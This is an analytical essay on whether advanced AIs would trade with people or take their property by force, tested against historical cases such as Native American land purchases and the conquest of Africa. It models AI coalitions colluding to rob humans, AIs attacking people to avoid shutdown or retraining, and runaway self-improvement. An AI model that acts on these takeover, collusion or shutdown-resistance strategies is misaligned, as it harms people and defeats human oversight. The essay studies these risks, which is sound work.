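Caravans of traders, typically 70 or 80 strong, travelled inland from the coast to get ivory, rubber and beeswax. They controlled the supply of guns, most of the villages they visited had no defences, and they could escape to the coast after a raid. Villagers could not outrun the traders or refuse to deal with them, but they could decide how much to have stored when a caravan arrived.

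A village with a large stock of ivory risked being plundered, while one with almost none was not worth the journey. Credit solved this problem by letting villagers keep their stocks low while traders paid in advance for goods to be collected later. The traders could not steal ivory that was still on a living elephant, so they had to pay someone to hunt the elephant. They usually paid in cloth, alcohol and tobacco, which villagers used up too quickly for the traders to take back.

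Once a village owed a caravan goods, the traders also had a reason to keep the villagers alive and to protect them from other caravans. If the villagers failed to deliver, the traders could plunder what little they had. When one chief could not repay a trader, the trader took ten men and ten goats instead.

Leeson draws on reports by about 20 European travellers, many of them traders. One wrote that creditors sometimes waited months or years for their goods. These reports are good evidence that credit was common, but they do not measure how much plunder it prevented.

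In Thompson's version, people produce only enough zinc to live on unless the AI pays in advance. Let E be the value to the AI of the zinc it would buy, I what it could get by ignoring people and using its time elsewhere, and β its discount factor for the wait between payment and delivery. It pays in advance if

$$\beta \ge \frac{I}{E}.$$

If E is 50 and I is 30, β must be at least 0.6. If the AI becomes better at finding zinc elsewhere and I rises to 49, β must be at least 0.98. Once I exceeds 50, no value of β is high enough. In this model, unlike the one with a monopolist, the AI trades with people it could rob, but those people have to live at subsistence level until somebody pays them.

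The method worked badly when traders wanted slaves or livestock, because villagers could not avoid having people and animals in the village. Leeson finds that travellers seldom mentioned such credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were a more important part of the trade. Villages with many slaves and cattle also charged traders a fee before doing business. Patient traders paid it, which covered some of the villagers' losses to impatient traders who attacked instead, but the fee did not stop the plunder.

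Much of what an AI might want from people already exists, including land, mines, power stations and computers. Villagers could leave rubber in the forest until a trader paid for it, but eight billion people cannot hide their farms and cities. So withholding future output would protect them only if the AI wanted their work more than their property. They would also need payment that the AI could not take back, such as the formula for a vaccine. If it paid in computers, it might be able to seize them again.

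The caravans also had to move on, so they could not stay to guard the villagers hunting elephants or tapping rubber. An AI that stayed could make people work under guard. It would then pay in advance only if paying cost less than guarding, or if willing workers produced enough extra to cover the difference in cost.

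## Whether other AIs would hold a strong one back

An AI that could rob people or force them to work might still face opposition from other AIs. If no AI were strong enough to take over alone, force would serve an AI better than trade only when enough AIs acted together, so the threshold would apply to a coalition's combined ability. People's safety would then depend on how easily such a coalition could form.

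### How power is spread

Barnett thinks no single AI will get far enough ahead to take over. He bases this partly on how wealth is spread among individuals, power among states and revenue among firms. In each case a few have a great deal and most have little, roughly following a Pareto distribution, but one holder rarely has more than about 80 per cent of the total. He expects something similar among AIs. Partly for this reason, he has put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10 per cent, though he thinks such a takeover may be much more likely in the very long run.

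This is some evidence against a lone ruler but weak evidence against a small coalition. In the best-known Pareto distribution, the richest fifth hold 80 per cent of the wealth, and the richest 1 per cent hold about 53 per cent. If power among AIs were distributed the same way, the strongest 1 per cent could form a coalition stronger than all the others combined. A coalition might also need less than 80 per cent of all strength. Under Tullock's formula with a decisiveness of 4, a side with two thirds of all strength wins 94 per cent of the time.

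Wealth and revenue also stay spread out partly because governments stop rich people and large firms from seizing what others own. Armed force is much more concentrated, because inside most countries one government commands nearly all the soldiers and heavy weapons. States are a better comparison for AIs that nobody can police, and no state has ever ruled the whole world. But an AI that captured a rival's computers could run more copies of itself on them, which a state can't do. One critic suggested that Barnett also look at power among biological species, where humans dominate. Barnett accepts revolutions as a reasonable comparison, and coalitions usually carry those out.

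### Why robbing people might frighten other AIs

A coalition that could win might still hold back because its members need property rights themselves. Like Barnett, Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that an AI that saw others rob people would wonder whether it was next. Even if nobody touched its holdings, it would find less to buy, because others who feared robbery would stop working and investing. Assadi works at Mechanize, the company Barnett co-founded.

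In his view, secure property is a focal point, which each AI respects because it expects the others to. AIs don't have to like people, fear them or want their labour, so people who produced nothing and lived on their investments would still be safe. AIs also wouldn't have to share some human instinct for property. Hunter-gatherers recognise little private property, and some groups ridicule, shun or even kill a skilled hunter who won't share his meat.

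Assadi's main example is Alaska, where everything except federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they could easily win the war that followed. He thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because seizing Alaskans' property would destroy everyone's trust in property.

In this example, Alaska's wealth shared among the roughly 340 million people in the other states would come to about $3,000 each, which is little compared with the risk of economic collapse. But AIs that robbed people early on might gain most of the world's wealth. Filan, who also interviewed Assadi for AXRP, raised another difference. Someone in Ohio is in much the same position as an Alaskan and can easily imagine being robbed next, but an AI that does valuable work may see little resemblance between itself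 and a person who does none.

His other example is Soviet Russia. Between 1918 and 1921, under a policy known as War Communism, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and abolished private trade. Lenin had predicted that Russia would be the greatest state in the world within six months. According to the figures Assadi gave on AXRP, industrial output instead fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 per cent.

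The First World War and the civil war caused some of this collapse, but the totals don't show how much. The Bolsheviks also took property from people who were using it to grow food and make goods. If AIs instead robbed people who produced nothing, output would fall only if the robbery frightened other AIs.

Portugal under the Inquisition offers some evidence that taking property from one group can make others afraid to trade. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of how inquisitors seized the assets of merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants generally, because they could not recover a loan from a debtor in prison. The victims were still trading, so their creditors had a direct reason to worry. If a strong AI seized people's property, other AIs would have that reason only if they had lent money to people or did business with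 them.

### When joining pays

The returns to force could jump suddenly once enough AIs join a coalition, as a small game shows. Suppose that ten equally strong AIs hold 6 units each and people hold 40. If at least six AIs join in robbing people, the robbers succeed and share the 40 units equally. If fewer join, the other AIs defeat the robbers, who lose everything. A successful robbery makes all property less secure, so each of the ten AIs loses 2 units, whether or not it took part.

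| Other AIs that join | What an AI ends with if it joins | What it ends with if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 10.7 | 6 |
| 6 | 9.7 | 4 |
| 9 | 8 | 4 |

Joining is worth nothing to an AI when four others join and 10.7 when five do. This discontinuity in returns occurs without any AI becoming stronger. The game has two stable outcomes. Either no AI joins and each keeps 6, or they all join and each ends with 8, depending on whether they expect the others to join.

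Assadi would say that the damage to property is much greater than 2. Suppose it is 5. If all ten AIs joined, each would end with 5, so they would all have done better to leave people alone. But an AI that expected the other nine to join would still join, because it would end with 5 instead of 1. So the damage gives AIs a good reason to prevent a robbery, but no reason to stay out of one that will succeed anyway.

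AIs' expectations of each other matter more than the damage. Suppose each AI thinks that every other AI has the same chance of joining, independently of the rest. It does better to join when that chance is above about 52 per cent if the damage is 2, and above about 55 per cent if the damage is 5. In either case, news that raised that estimate from 50 to 60 per cent would lead ten peaceful AIs to turn to robbery.

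Filan worried about a chain reaction of this kind. He imagined that each AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing something from people, and that one seizure would leave the others with less reason to hold back. If those chances were independent, there would be a 39 per cent chance of at least one seizure among 100 AIs, and a 92 per cent chance among 500. Assadi told AXRP that this was somewhat concerning. He suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the system, as the other AIs do in the game when five or fewer join. But each AI would have to trust that enough others would help.

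### Whether an AI should fear being next

Filan's strongest objection on AXRP was that AIs could choose to exclude only those who do nothing useful, so AIs with work to do would feel safe. Assadi replied that better AIs will keep arriving, so an AI that is useful today will one day be in people's position, owning property but producing nothing. It would therefore not want to help establish a rule that anyone who does not work loses everything.

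That reply depends on AI progress continuing, and on old AIs surviving as separate owners instead of turning into new AIs. Assadi said if AIs can always upgrade themselves, perhaps people can too. Filan thought this would be harder for people, because engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade and nobody designed the human brain that way.

The fear of being next also depends on how strength is divided. Suppose any group with more than half of all strength can rob the rest without loss, and the group's members can then do the same to each other. Say people have a strength of 2 and two AIs have strengths of 4 and 5. Together, the AIs could easily rob the people. But the stronger AI would then have more than half of the remaining strength and could rob the weaker one, so the weaker AI would refuse to join.

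People were safe with two AIs, but adding a third, with a strength of 3, puts them in danger. The three AIs can rob people without then robbing each other, because none of them has more than half of the remaining strength of 12. Two of them could rob the third, but the stronger of the two could then rob the weaker, so the weaker would refuse to take part.

AI progress can make people safe again. If the AIs expect the strongest of them to grow from 5 to 8, the other two have a reason to protect people. The strongest AI would then have just under half of the total strength of 17, but if people's 2 units were gone, it would have more than half of the remaining 15. In this example, though, the other AIs have this reason only because people have some strength, and robbing people who had none would not make any AI less safe. Assadi's claim that property protects the powerless therefore needs a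 further condition, such as real uncertainty among AIs about where the robbery would stop.

One group of AIs might be so far ahead that it had nothing to fear from the others. Assadi suggested that weaker AIs could still go on a kind of general strike, refusing to work for the same wages after seeing what happened to people. Filan answered that the strong AIs might destroy the weak ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi thought that the weak AIs could wreck their own computers first, and that the economy might always need small, cheap AIs for simple jobs. The strike would protect people only if the strong AIs lost more from it than they gained by taking what people owned.

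### Other rules the AIs could settle on

AIs might be able to agree on a different rule that served them as well as the present one but excluded humans. Assadi considers three: property rights for a single AI, for the AIs best at acting together, or for all AIs and no humans.

A single AI could keep everything if it outgrew the rest of civilisation so quickly that others' fear of it couldn't hold it back. Some researchers expect this because AIs that improve AI software could speed up their own improvement. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, the outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. More efficient software does more research on the same computers. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles the rate of research, so the next doubling takes less time, while if r is below 1 it takes more.

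Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r is above 1, based on estimates he calls extremely noisy. Those estimates come mostly from periods when researchers also had growing supplies of computers and data, which would not grow much during a very rapid acceleration. He therefore puts the chance of such a runaway at 5 to 10 per cent. That figure is his own judgement, and his argument gives no reason to think people would be protected if the runaway happened.

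AIs that were far better than people at acting together might respect only each other's property, much as people respect each other's property but not that of animals. Assadi replies that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on the beach, and leaves his property alone. This example is weaker than he suggests, because the police would stop Amazon from taking the ice cream. He relies more on the fact that Amazon and the ice cream seller grew up within one system of property. He accepts that groups with no shared legal system have sometimes fared much worse, and discusses several colonial cases.

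On AXRP, Filan suggested that AIs might make a leap in cooperation as large as the invention of language. For instance, they might simulate a possible partner to see whether it would cheat. Assadi answered that AIs which did not make such a leap would have the same reason to worry as people.

A rule that gave property only to AIs would be simple and easy to recognise. Assadi asks why AIs would choose to draw the line between themselves and people when many other lines are possible. Groups that included both people and AIs might compete with each other, and most divisions never lead to war. But he thinks the line between people and AIs would become much more prominent if people kept all AIs as slaves, because AIs would then share a grievance. This is one of his reasons for giving AIs rights.

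His case is strongest if AI progress is slow and uneven. When he wrote, around the start of 2026, the best AIs could beat nearly all professional programmers in competitions but could not fully replace a junior developer. He expects gaps like this to produce a long period in which AIs work alongside people and come to depend on human property law. If the gaps closed within a few years, AIs might have little time to acquire property. His case also depends on lawmakers letting AIs own property, because an AI that owns nothing has no holdings to lose if property law collapses.

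### What legal rights would change

Salib and Goldstein make a similar proposal that doesn't rely on rivalry between AIs. They model all AIs as one player and people as the other. They group the AIs because copies of a single system might share its goals and act together, and because the first very capable system might discourage investment in others. Each cell below lists the AI's payoff first.

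| | People attack | People hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI holds back | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

For people, attacking includes switching a misaligned AI off or retraining it. A company has good reason to do this, since an AI that shares more of its goals is worth more to it, and the law lets it delete its own software. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If they hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Whatever people do, the AI does better by attacking, so attacking is its dominant strategy. The same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. Threatening the AI with punishment changes little, because it already expects people to switch it off.

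Suppose the law gave AIs only a right not to be deleted or retrained, while their owners could still make them work. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that obeyed would get 1,500 and people would get 3,500. The AI would do better to obey, because it would get only 1,000 by fighting owners who exploit it. But if people later became kinder and left it alone, it would do better to attack, because it would then get 5,000 instead of 3,000.

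This kind of peace is also fragile. The AI must get more than 1,000 by obeying, and people must get more than 3,000 or they would rather leave it alone. Both conditions can hold because a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, which the two sides can divide. If it were worth only 3,999, there would be too little to meet both conditions. The AI would also doubt that people would keep their promise, because everything it gained from these rights would come at people's expense.

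People and AIs could both gain from contracts that a court can enforce, such as an agreement to exchange a vaccine formula for computing time. They could not make an enforceable contract never to fight, because the loser would have no court left to sue in. The AI would also need property rights to keep what it earned, and a right to sue anyone who damaged it, so that people could not dictate terms by threatening to destroy it. If enough small exchanges follow, trade becomes worth more than the payoff of 5,000 from a surprise attack.

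Peace is then stable, but so is war, as in the game with ten AIs. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Let T be the total value of lasting trade to the AI, and q the chance it gives to people keeping the peace. Trading is worth qT on average, and attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q). The AI does better by trading when

$$q > \frac{1000}{T-4000}.$$

If T is 5,100, the AI must be 91 per cent sure that people will keep the peace. If T is 6,000, it must be 50 per cent sure, and if T is 10,000, only 17 per cent. So trade has to be worth much more than a surprise attack for a very suspicious AI to choose it. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights would also reduce suspicion, because it would show that people meant to trade.

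There is evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In these cases each group had something to gain from the other's prosperity, but an AI would not gain from people's prosperity once they had nothing left to sell it.

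### If the AIs collude

Treating all AIs as one player assumes they would collude, which Barnett and Assadi doubt. Barnett expects AIs from different companies to have different goals, and he expects later training to make even copies of the same system differ. Identical copies might also each want things for themselves, as identical twins do. He thinks AIs will become able to act together only gradually, so people would see power becoming concentrated and could pull back before the harm became extreme.

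A critic replied that people have often seen a danger coming and failed to stop it, as with climate change and ransomware. In the game with ten AIs, six could also collude by agreeing only on when to act and how to divide the 40, and money or computing power would be easy to divide. Assadi points out that AIs would face the usual obstacles to bargaining, since they might hide their strength or break their promises. Those obstacles would make it harder for AIs to conspire, but also harder for the others to organise a defence.

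Salib and Goldstein concede that if an AI could easily coordinate with many copies of itself, contract and property rights might no longer prevent conflict. They would therefore deny AIs any broad right to privacy and the right to copy themselves without oversight. These limits would help only while people could enforce them.

### If the AIs rewrite property law

AIs could also take from people by changing the law, which might alarm other owners less than open robbery. Assadi observes that property law has varied widely between societies, and people once owned slaves but no longer can. When the United States abolished slavery in 1865, it paid most slave owners nothing, yet investors went on building railways and factories. A government can abolish one kind of property without frightening the owners of every other kind, provided it clearly distinguishes between them.

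A tax could have the same effect as seizure, but more slowly. A tax of 2 per cent a year would halve people's wealth in about 34 years if that wealth did not grow. Homeowners already pay yearly property taxes without expecting the state to take their houses. Assadi's argument is therefore stronger against sudden, total seizure than against gradual loss. An AI that expected to become obsolete would have a reason to oppose a tax on idle owners, but not a tax that fell only on humans.

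Salib and Goldstein offer some reassurance by pointing out that few governments tax foreign companies and immigrants so heavily that their rights become worthless, even though these groups often cannot vote. A country that did so would lose the business they bring. People who lived on investments would have less of this protection, because their land and factories would remain after the owners had lost them.

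### If the AIs come to own nearly everything

An AI with property rights could become rich and spend its money on weapons, influence or improvements to itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would increase the danger if an AI that people might have defeated used those rights to become too strong to defeat. They reply that, in their model, war is practically certain without rights, so rights can only prevent or delay it.

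But delaying a war could be very harmful. Suppose people would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war against the AI today, and a 10 per cent chance after it had grown rich. If lasting peace were as good for people as victory, granting the AI rights would be worthwhile only if they had at least a two-in-three chance of bringing lasting peace. That chance would have to be higher if war today were not certain without those rights.

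Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence, and could require them to report how they use their computers. An AI with property would have something to lose if it broke these rules. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how much the offence helped the AI become uncontrollable, because the offence might not yet have harmed anyone. People could also strengthen their own position, for example with an off-switch, which would make war riskier for the AI even if it worked only some of the time.

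AIs may be less tempted to rob people if ownership spreads among the AIs. Suppose people hold only 4 of the 100 units in the game with ten AIs, and each AI holds 9.6. With damage of 2, an AI would join a robbery only if it thought each of the others was more than 77 per cent likely to join, compared with 52 per cent when people held 40. This assumes the AIs remain equally strong. If one of the ten bought up four of the others and took over their strength, it would need only one partner instead of five.

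## When unequal societies traded and when they took

In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith wrote that when Europeans discovered America and the sea route to India, they were so much stronger than the people there that they could commit every sort of injustice with impunity. He hoped that the two sides would one day be equally strong, because he thought only mutual fear could make independent nations respect each other's rights. He expected trade to help equalize their strength by spreading knowledge.

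His remark describes something like a switching point. But Europeans often traded for a long time with people weaker than themselves, in some places for centuries, and then took most of what those people had within a few decades. What changed in those decades may help show whether growing ability alone would make an AI switch from trade to force.

### Buying land in North America

Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, asked why settlers and Native American nations so often bargained over land, and why they later fought. In their model, both sides compare the losses and effort of fighting with those of bargaining, and the price of land depends on what each side expects to happen in a fight. A raid becomes more likely if fighting gets easier, for example because one side has better weapons, or if bargaining gets harder. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading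 in the American West* describes how bargaining gets harder when land ownership is unclear, because a buyer may pay one tribe and then face a claim from another.

Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that, by their counts, treaties outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, and battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. Fighting increased sharply after the Civil War, and in 1871 Congress stopped making treaties with Native nations.

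By the twentieth century, the US government had paid about $800 million for Native land, a total that the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* takes from Anderson and McChesney. Spread over the 1.9 billion acres of the 48 adjoining states, that is about 42 cents an acre. From 1820, the government charged settlers at least $1.25 an acre for public land.

The United States kept buying land from Native nations long after it became the stronger party. At the end of the eighteenth century, its population east of the Mississippi was at least 20 times that of the Native nations there. In *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000), Eric Kades argues that it kept buying because war was destructive and expensive. In King Philip's War, which ended in 1676, Native forces damaged or destroyed more than half the towns of Plymouth Colony, and one in twelve of the colony's men died. George Washington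 advised Congress in 1783 that a war could win nothing but land, which the government could buy for less. His Secretary of War, Henry Knox, gave similar advice in 1790.

So far this supports Barnett's side of the dispute, since a much stronger party traded because war would have cost more. But the same leaders would presumably have chosen war if it had been cheaper. Kades thinks colonists and later Americans looked for the least expensive way to get the land, and would have been more brutal if brutality had cost less.

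### When a purchase was really extortion

Kades accepts that the United States took few acres by direct force, but he considers the choice between raid and trade too simple. Officials also bluffed, bribed chiefs and threatened war. In 1823, the Supreme Court ruled in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* that only the government could buy land from Native nations. Sellers could not look for a better offer, so prices stayed low. Settlers lowered prices further by spreading disease and killing the game that Native people hunted. In 1830, Georgia's governor described treaties as a way to get "ignorant, intractable, and savage people" to give up their land without bloodshed.

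Many of these purchases were therefore closer to extortion than to trade. The owners sold because they expected something worse if they refused. *The elasticity of force* (Wood 1992), a thesis on the terms of these treaties, concludes that the government used its superior military strength to reduce the prices it paid.

Violence could also lower the price of land before bargaining began. *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) models this in four steps. Settlers choose how much violence to use, the landowners choose how much to resist, the settlers make an offer, and the landowners either accept it or go to war.

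A simplified example shows why the first step matters. Suppose some land is worth 100 to its owners, who would have a 40 per cent chance of keeping it in a war. If we ignore their losses in the fighting, they won't sell for less than 40. If the settlers first burn the owners' crops and reduce that chance to 20 per cent, the price falls to 20. The settlers gain from the violence if it costs them less than 20. A historian who counted only treaties and battles would record the sale but not the crop burning that lowered the price.

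Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo don't test their model on data, but Wood's result is consistent with it. The many early treaties are therefore good evidence that the United States avoided open war, but much weaker evidence that it traded on terms both sides would have chosen freely.

How newcomers treated their neighbours depended on what they wanted from them as well as on how strong the newcomers were. Kades suggests that this may be why the French got on better with Native nations than the British did. French traders wanted furs, and Native trappers were much better than the French at getting them. The British mostly wanted land, and their farmers wanted to clear the forests where those trappers hunted.

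Relations were also better where neither side could easily win. The historian Richard White has shown that Europeans and Native nations around the Great Lakes had to accommodate each other as long as neither could get its way by force. Kades also cites a study of the California gold rush, where almost every miner had a gun and no government was nearby. The miners divided the ground into claims of roughly equal value and seldom fought. Smith would have expected this from equal strength, although the miners also shared a language and were after the same thing.

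### Who paid for the fighting

Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the later violence to the army. Early settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or call out a local militia, so they bore the danger and expense of a war. Once the country had a large professional army, settlers and railway companies could leave most of the danger to soldiers and most of the expense to taxpayers.

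Suppose that some land is worth 100 to settlers, its owners would sell it for 40, and taking it by force would cost 70 in lives and money. Settlers who bear that whole cost gain 30 by fighting and 60 by buying, so they buy. If the army bears 60 of the 70, the settlers gain 90 by fighting. The country as a whole still gains only 30 from the war, but the settlers asking for it do better than they would by buying.

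In this example, the settlers' switching point moves because somebody else pays for the fighting, so they turn to force even though they have become no better at it. The same could happen with an AI that fought using other people's machines or money, or with a coalition member that left the fighting to the others.

An army may also want wars for its own benefit. Anderson and McChesney quote Smith's observation that a militiaman remains mainly a labourer or tradesman, while a professional is mainly a soldier. They argue that professional soldiers gain from war even when it harms their country. Officers could win promotion by fighting, and after 1865 the army needed a reason to stay large.

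It is hard to tell how much of the change the army caused. The United States had kept a small regular army since its early years, with about 16,000 men on the eve of the Civil War, and Congress authorised about 54,000 in 1866. By then, settlers had also reached the Great Plains, where many peoples followed the bison and had less clearly defined rights to land, which Anderson and McChesney think made bargaining harder. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo suggest instead that settlers used more violence against peoples with closer ties to their land, and that all-out war was more likely where people depended less on settlers' goods.

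Canada offers a partial test of the claim that the American army made war more likely. Its prairie peoples followed the same bison herds, but Canada had no comparable army in the region. It sent about 300 mounted police in 1874 and signed eleven large treaties between 1871 and 1921. There was little fighting apart from an uprising in 1885. This fits the claim and suggests that unclear rights to land did not make war inevitable. But Canada also had far fewer settlers competing for the land. After the bison disappeared, its officials also coerced people without fighting them, by withholding food from those who refused to move to reserves.

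### Indian Removal

The US government carried out one of its largest expulsions before the army grew. The Indian Removal Act of 1830 allowed the president to offer eastern nations land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their own. The Cherokee, most of whom lived in Georgia and neighbouring states, had by then adopted a written constitution and started a newspaper, and many farmed much as their white neighbours did. When Georgia tried to impose its laws on them, they sued. The Supreme Court ruled in their favour in 1832, but Georgia ignored the ruling.

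In December 1835, a small group of Cherokee without authority from their government signed a treaty giving up all the nation's eastern land for $5 million. About 15,000 Cherokee signed a petition against it, but the Senate approved it by a one-vote margin. In 1838, soldiers rounded up most of those who had stayed and sent them west. A common estimate is that 4,000 of roughly 16,000 people died. A count of treaties and battles would also record this as one treaty and no battles.

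Assadi argues that removal was a mistake even from the United States' own point of view. Thomas Jefferson, president from 1801 to 1809, had wanted Native nations to take up modern farming, which would greatly reduce the land they needed. Assadi says this policy was working well for the Cherokee when Andrew Jackson abandoned it in the 1830s, out of racism and because the government could not keep white settlers off Cherokee land. Other Native nations then had less reason to trust American promises, which made later wars worse.

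Indian removal was certainly expensive. *A Note on Economic Depressions and Native American Opportunities* (Nichols, 2021) describes American expansion as an expensive and highly organised undertaking involving financiers, land speculators, planters and governments. In Florida, many Seminoles refused to leave and fought from 1835 to 1842. The website Access Genealogy lists 41,122 soldiers who served in that war and 3,926 in the operation against the Cherokee, but gives no source for either figure. Estimates of the war's cost to the government usually run from $30 million to $40 million, compared with total federal spending of about $18 million in 1835.

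The land was also very valuable. Much of what the southern nations gave up became cotton plantations. The number of enslaved people in Alabama and Mississippi rose from about 183,000 in 1830 to about 449,000 in 1840, as planters brought them in to grow cotton. Federal land sales nationwide, including some of this land, raised about $25 million in 1836. Carlos, Feir and Redish (2022) argue in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* that economic historians misunderstand American growth when they leave out how the country got its land.

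We can't tell from this whether removal benefited the United States, because nobody can observe what the country would have gained from a slower policy. But planters and speculators got the land, while taxpayers and soldiers bore much of the burden. Removal could therefore have been worse for the country as a whole than a slower policy and still have benefited the people who pressed for it.

The damage to trust is also hard to measure. Native nations kept signing treaties after removal, including 52 between 1853 and 1856. They may have trusted the government less and signed because they had no better choice. The wars on the Plains had other causes, including the loss of the bison.

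Another problem with Assadi's comparison is that Jefferson's policy was itself partly coercive. In a private letter of 1803, he wrote that he would be glad to see influential Native people run into debt at government trading posts, because they would then give up land to pay it off. After Jefferson's time, according to a study reviewed in People's World's *New study investigates plunder of Native American land*, vast amounts of the money promised in treaties went to traders who claimed that Native people owed them for food and other goods.

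In the African villages that Leeson studied, debt gave traders a reason to keep their debtors alive, because the debtors could repay only with goods they had not yet produced. Native Americans in debt, however, already owned land that their creditors' government wanted. Without removal, Native nations would therefore still have lost land under pressure, but more slowly.

In 1887, Native nations still held about 138 million acres. A law passed that year divided many reservations into private plots and opened much of the remaining land to settlers, and by 1934 the total had fallen to about 48 million. The United States took most of that land by changing property rules, when Native armed resistance had almost ended.

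### Africa after quinine

Europeans traded on the coast of West Africa for about four hundred years before they conquered the interior. The Portuguese built a fort at Elmina, in what is now Ghana, in 1482. For most of those four centuries, European merchants stayed near the sea, and many paid rents and duties to African rulers.

This trade was terrible for the people who were its main merchandise. European ships carried off about 12.5 million Africans as slaves. Their captains bought most of them from African rulers and merchants, who had captured or bought them. Two strong parties can thus trade with each other while one or both use force on somebody weaker.

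Europeans stayed on the coast partly because of African armies and partly because of disease. Between 1817 and 1836, British soldiers in Sierra Leone died at a rate of about 48 per cent a year, mostly from malaria and yellow fever. At that rate, a government holding territory there would have had to replace about half its garrison every year.

In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick argues that technology then made conquest cheap. Steamships could carry men and guns up African rivers against the current, and the drug quinine protected Europeans against malaria. Of the 48 Europeans who took two steamers up the Niger in 1832, only nine survived. In 1854, twelve Europeans made a similar voyage, taking quinine every day, and none died.

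From the 1860s, European soldiers had better rifles, which they could reload quickly while lying down, and in 1884 Hiram Maxim invented a machine gun that reloaded itself. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army killed about 11,000 opponents and lost about 50 men. European states controlled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine tenths by 1914.

The European conquest of Africa is the clearest of these cases of behaviour changing abruptly after ability had changed gradually. The tools arrived over half a century, and most of the conquest took about thirty years. The tools made African land much easier to take but did far less to raise its value. In the takeover inequality, p rose and C fell, while W, what Europeans could earn by trade, stayed much the same.

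But the tools alone don't explain the timing. Quinine had proved effective on the Niger three decades before the main rush for territory began. European governments moved quickly in the 1880s partly because they were competing with one another, and each feared that a rival would claim a region first and shut out its merchants.

Assadi expects several strong parties to restrain each other, because each would fear that robbery might spread to its own property. European states avoided this restraint by agreeing, at a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, on rules for recognising each other's new claims on the African coast. No African ruler took part. They had done something similar in North America. Kades explains that the rule that discovery gave a right to land settled disputes only between European nations, and did not directly govern their relations with the people who lived there.

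These rules are historical examples of the alternative that worries Assadi, in which the strong respect each other's property but nobody else's. The conquest of Africa did not make European investors fear for their own houses.

Europeans owed their advantage to tools that others could also use, not to a sudden gain in intelligence or planning ability. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia bought large numbers of modern rifles from European dealers. In 1896, at Adwa, his army of about 100,000 defeated an Italian force of fewer than 20,000, and Ethiopia remained independent for another forty years. This bears out Smith's hope that trade would make nations more equal in force, although few African rulers got enough weapons in time.

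Africans elsewhere kept very different amounts of land. In the Gold Coast, a British colony in what is now Ghana, most farmers kept their land, and by 1911 they had made the colony the world's largest exporter of cocoa. Few Europeans wanted to settle there, and Britain gained from the farmers' output. In South Africa, where many Europeans had settled, a 1913 law restricted African landownership to reserves covering about 7 per cent of the country, although Africans made up about two thirds of the population.

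### A company that became a government

The English East India Company received its charter in 1600 and spent most of the next century and a half trading. It bought Indian cloth and spices, largely with silver shipped from England. In 1686, while still weak, it went to war with the Mughal Empire, which then ruled most of India, and lost. By 1690 it had agreed to pay a fine of 150,000 rupees and had to ask the emperor's pardon before it could trade again.

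Seventy years later, the Company took control of Bengal, the richest province in India. The Mughal Empire had broken up after the emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707, leaving provincial rulers to fight each other. The Company, meanwhile, had built an army to fight the French. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 of its soldiers against the Bengal ruler's army of about 50,000. Most of the larger army never fought, because its commander, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to change sides in return for the throne. Bengali bankers supported the plot.

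In 1765, after another victory, the Company obtained the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring regions, home to about 20 million people. It still paid Bengal's weavers for cloth, but now with taxes collected from their own province, and it largely stopped sending silver there. The Company had replaced part of its trade with coercion while exporting much the same goods.

The change took eight years, after a century and a half of mostly peaceful business. The Company had well-drilled soldiers and could borrow heavily to pay them, but it became the stronger party largely because its opponents became divided. An AI could likewise pass its switching point without improving, if the governments restraining it fell out with each other.

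Bengal's taxes then let the Company hire more soldiers, who won it more territory to tax. By the early nineteenth century, the Company had an army of around 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. The winner grew stronger by using what it had seized, a return on coercion that the early model of a single war leaves out.

The growth was not automatic, because Indian rulers bought guns, hired European officers and trained infantry as the Company did. In 1780, the army of Mysore, a kingdom in the south, destroyed a Company force at Pollilur. The Company defeated Mysore for good only in 1799, after four wars and with help from other Indian states.

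Assadi points out that the British did not confiscate all property in India, and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. When British rule ended in 1947, more than 500 Indian princes still ruled about two fifths of the subcontinent. Leaving a prince in place saved the British the cost of governing his people, and gave him a reason to stay loyal, since he could lose what he had kept.

But such princes held their thrones at Britain's discretion. In 1856, the Company annexed Awadh, a large northern state whose rulers had been its allies for decades. Earlier, it had promised the Mughal emperor 2.6 million rupees a year in return for the right to tax Bengal, but it stopped paying within ten years. The emperor faced a commitment problem, since by then he could do nothing to enforce the promise.

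### Tasmania

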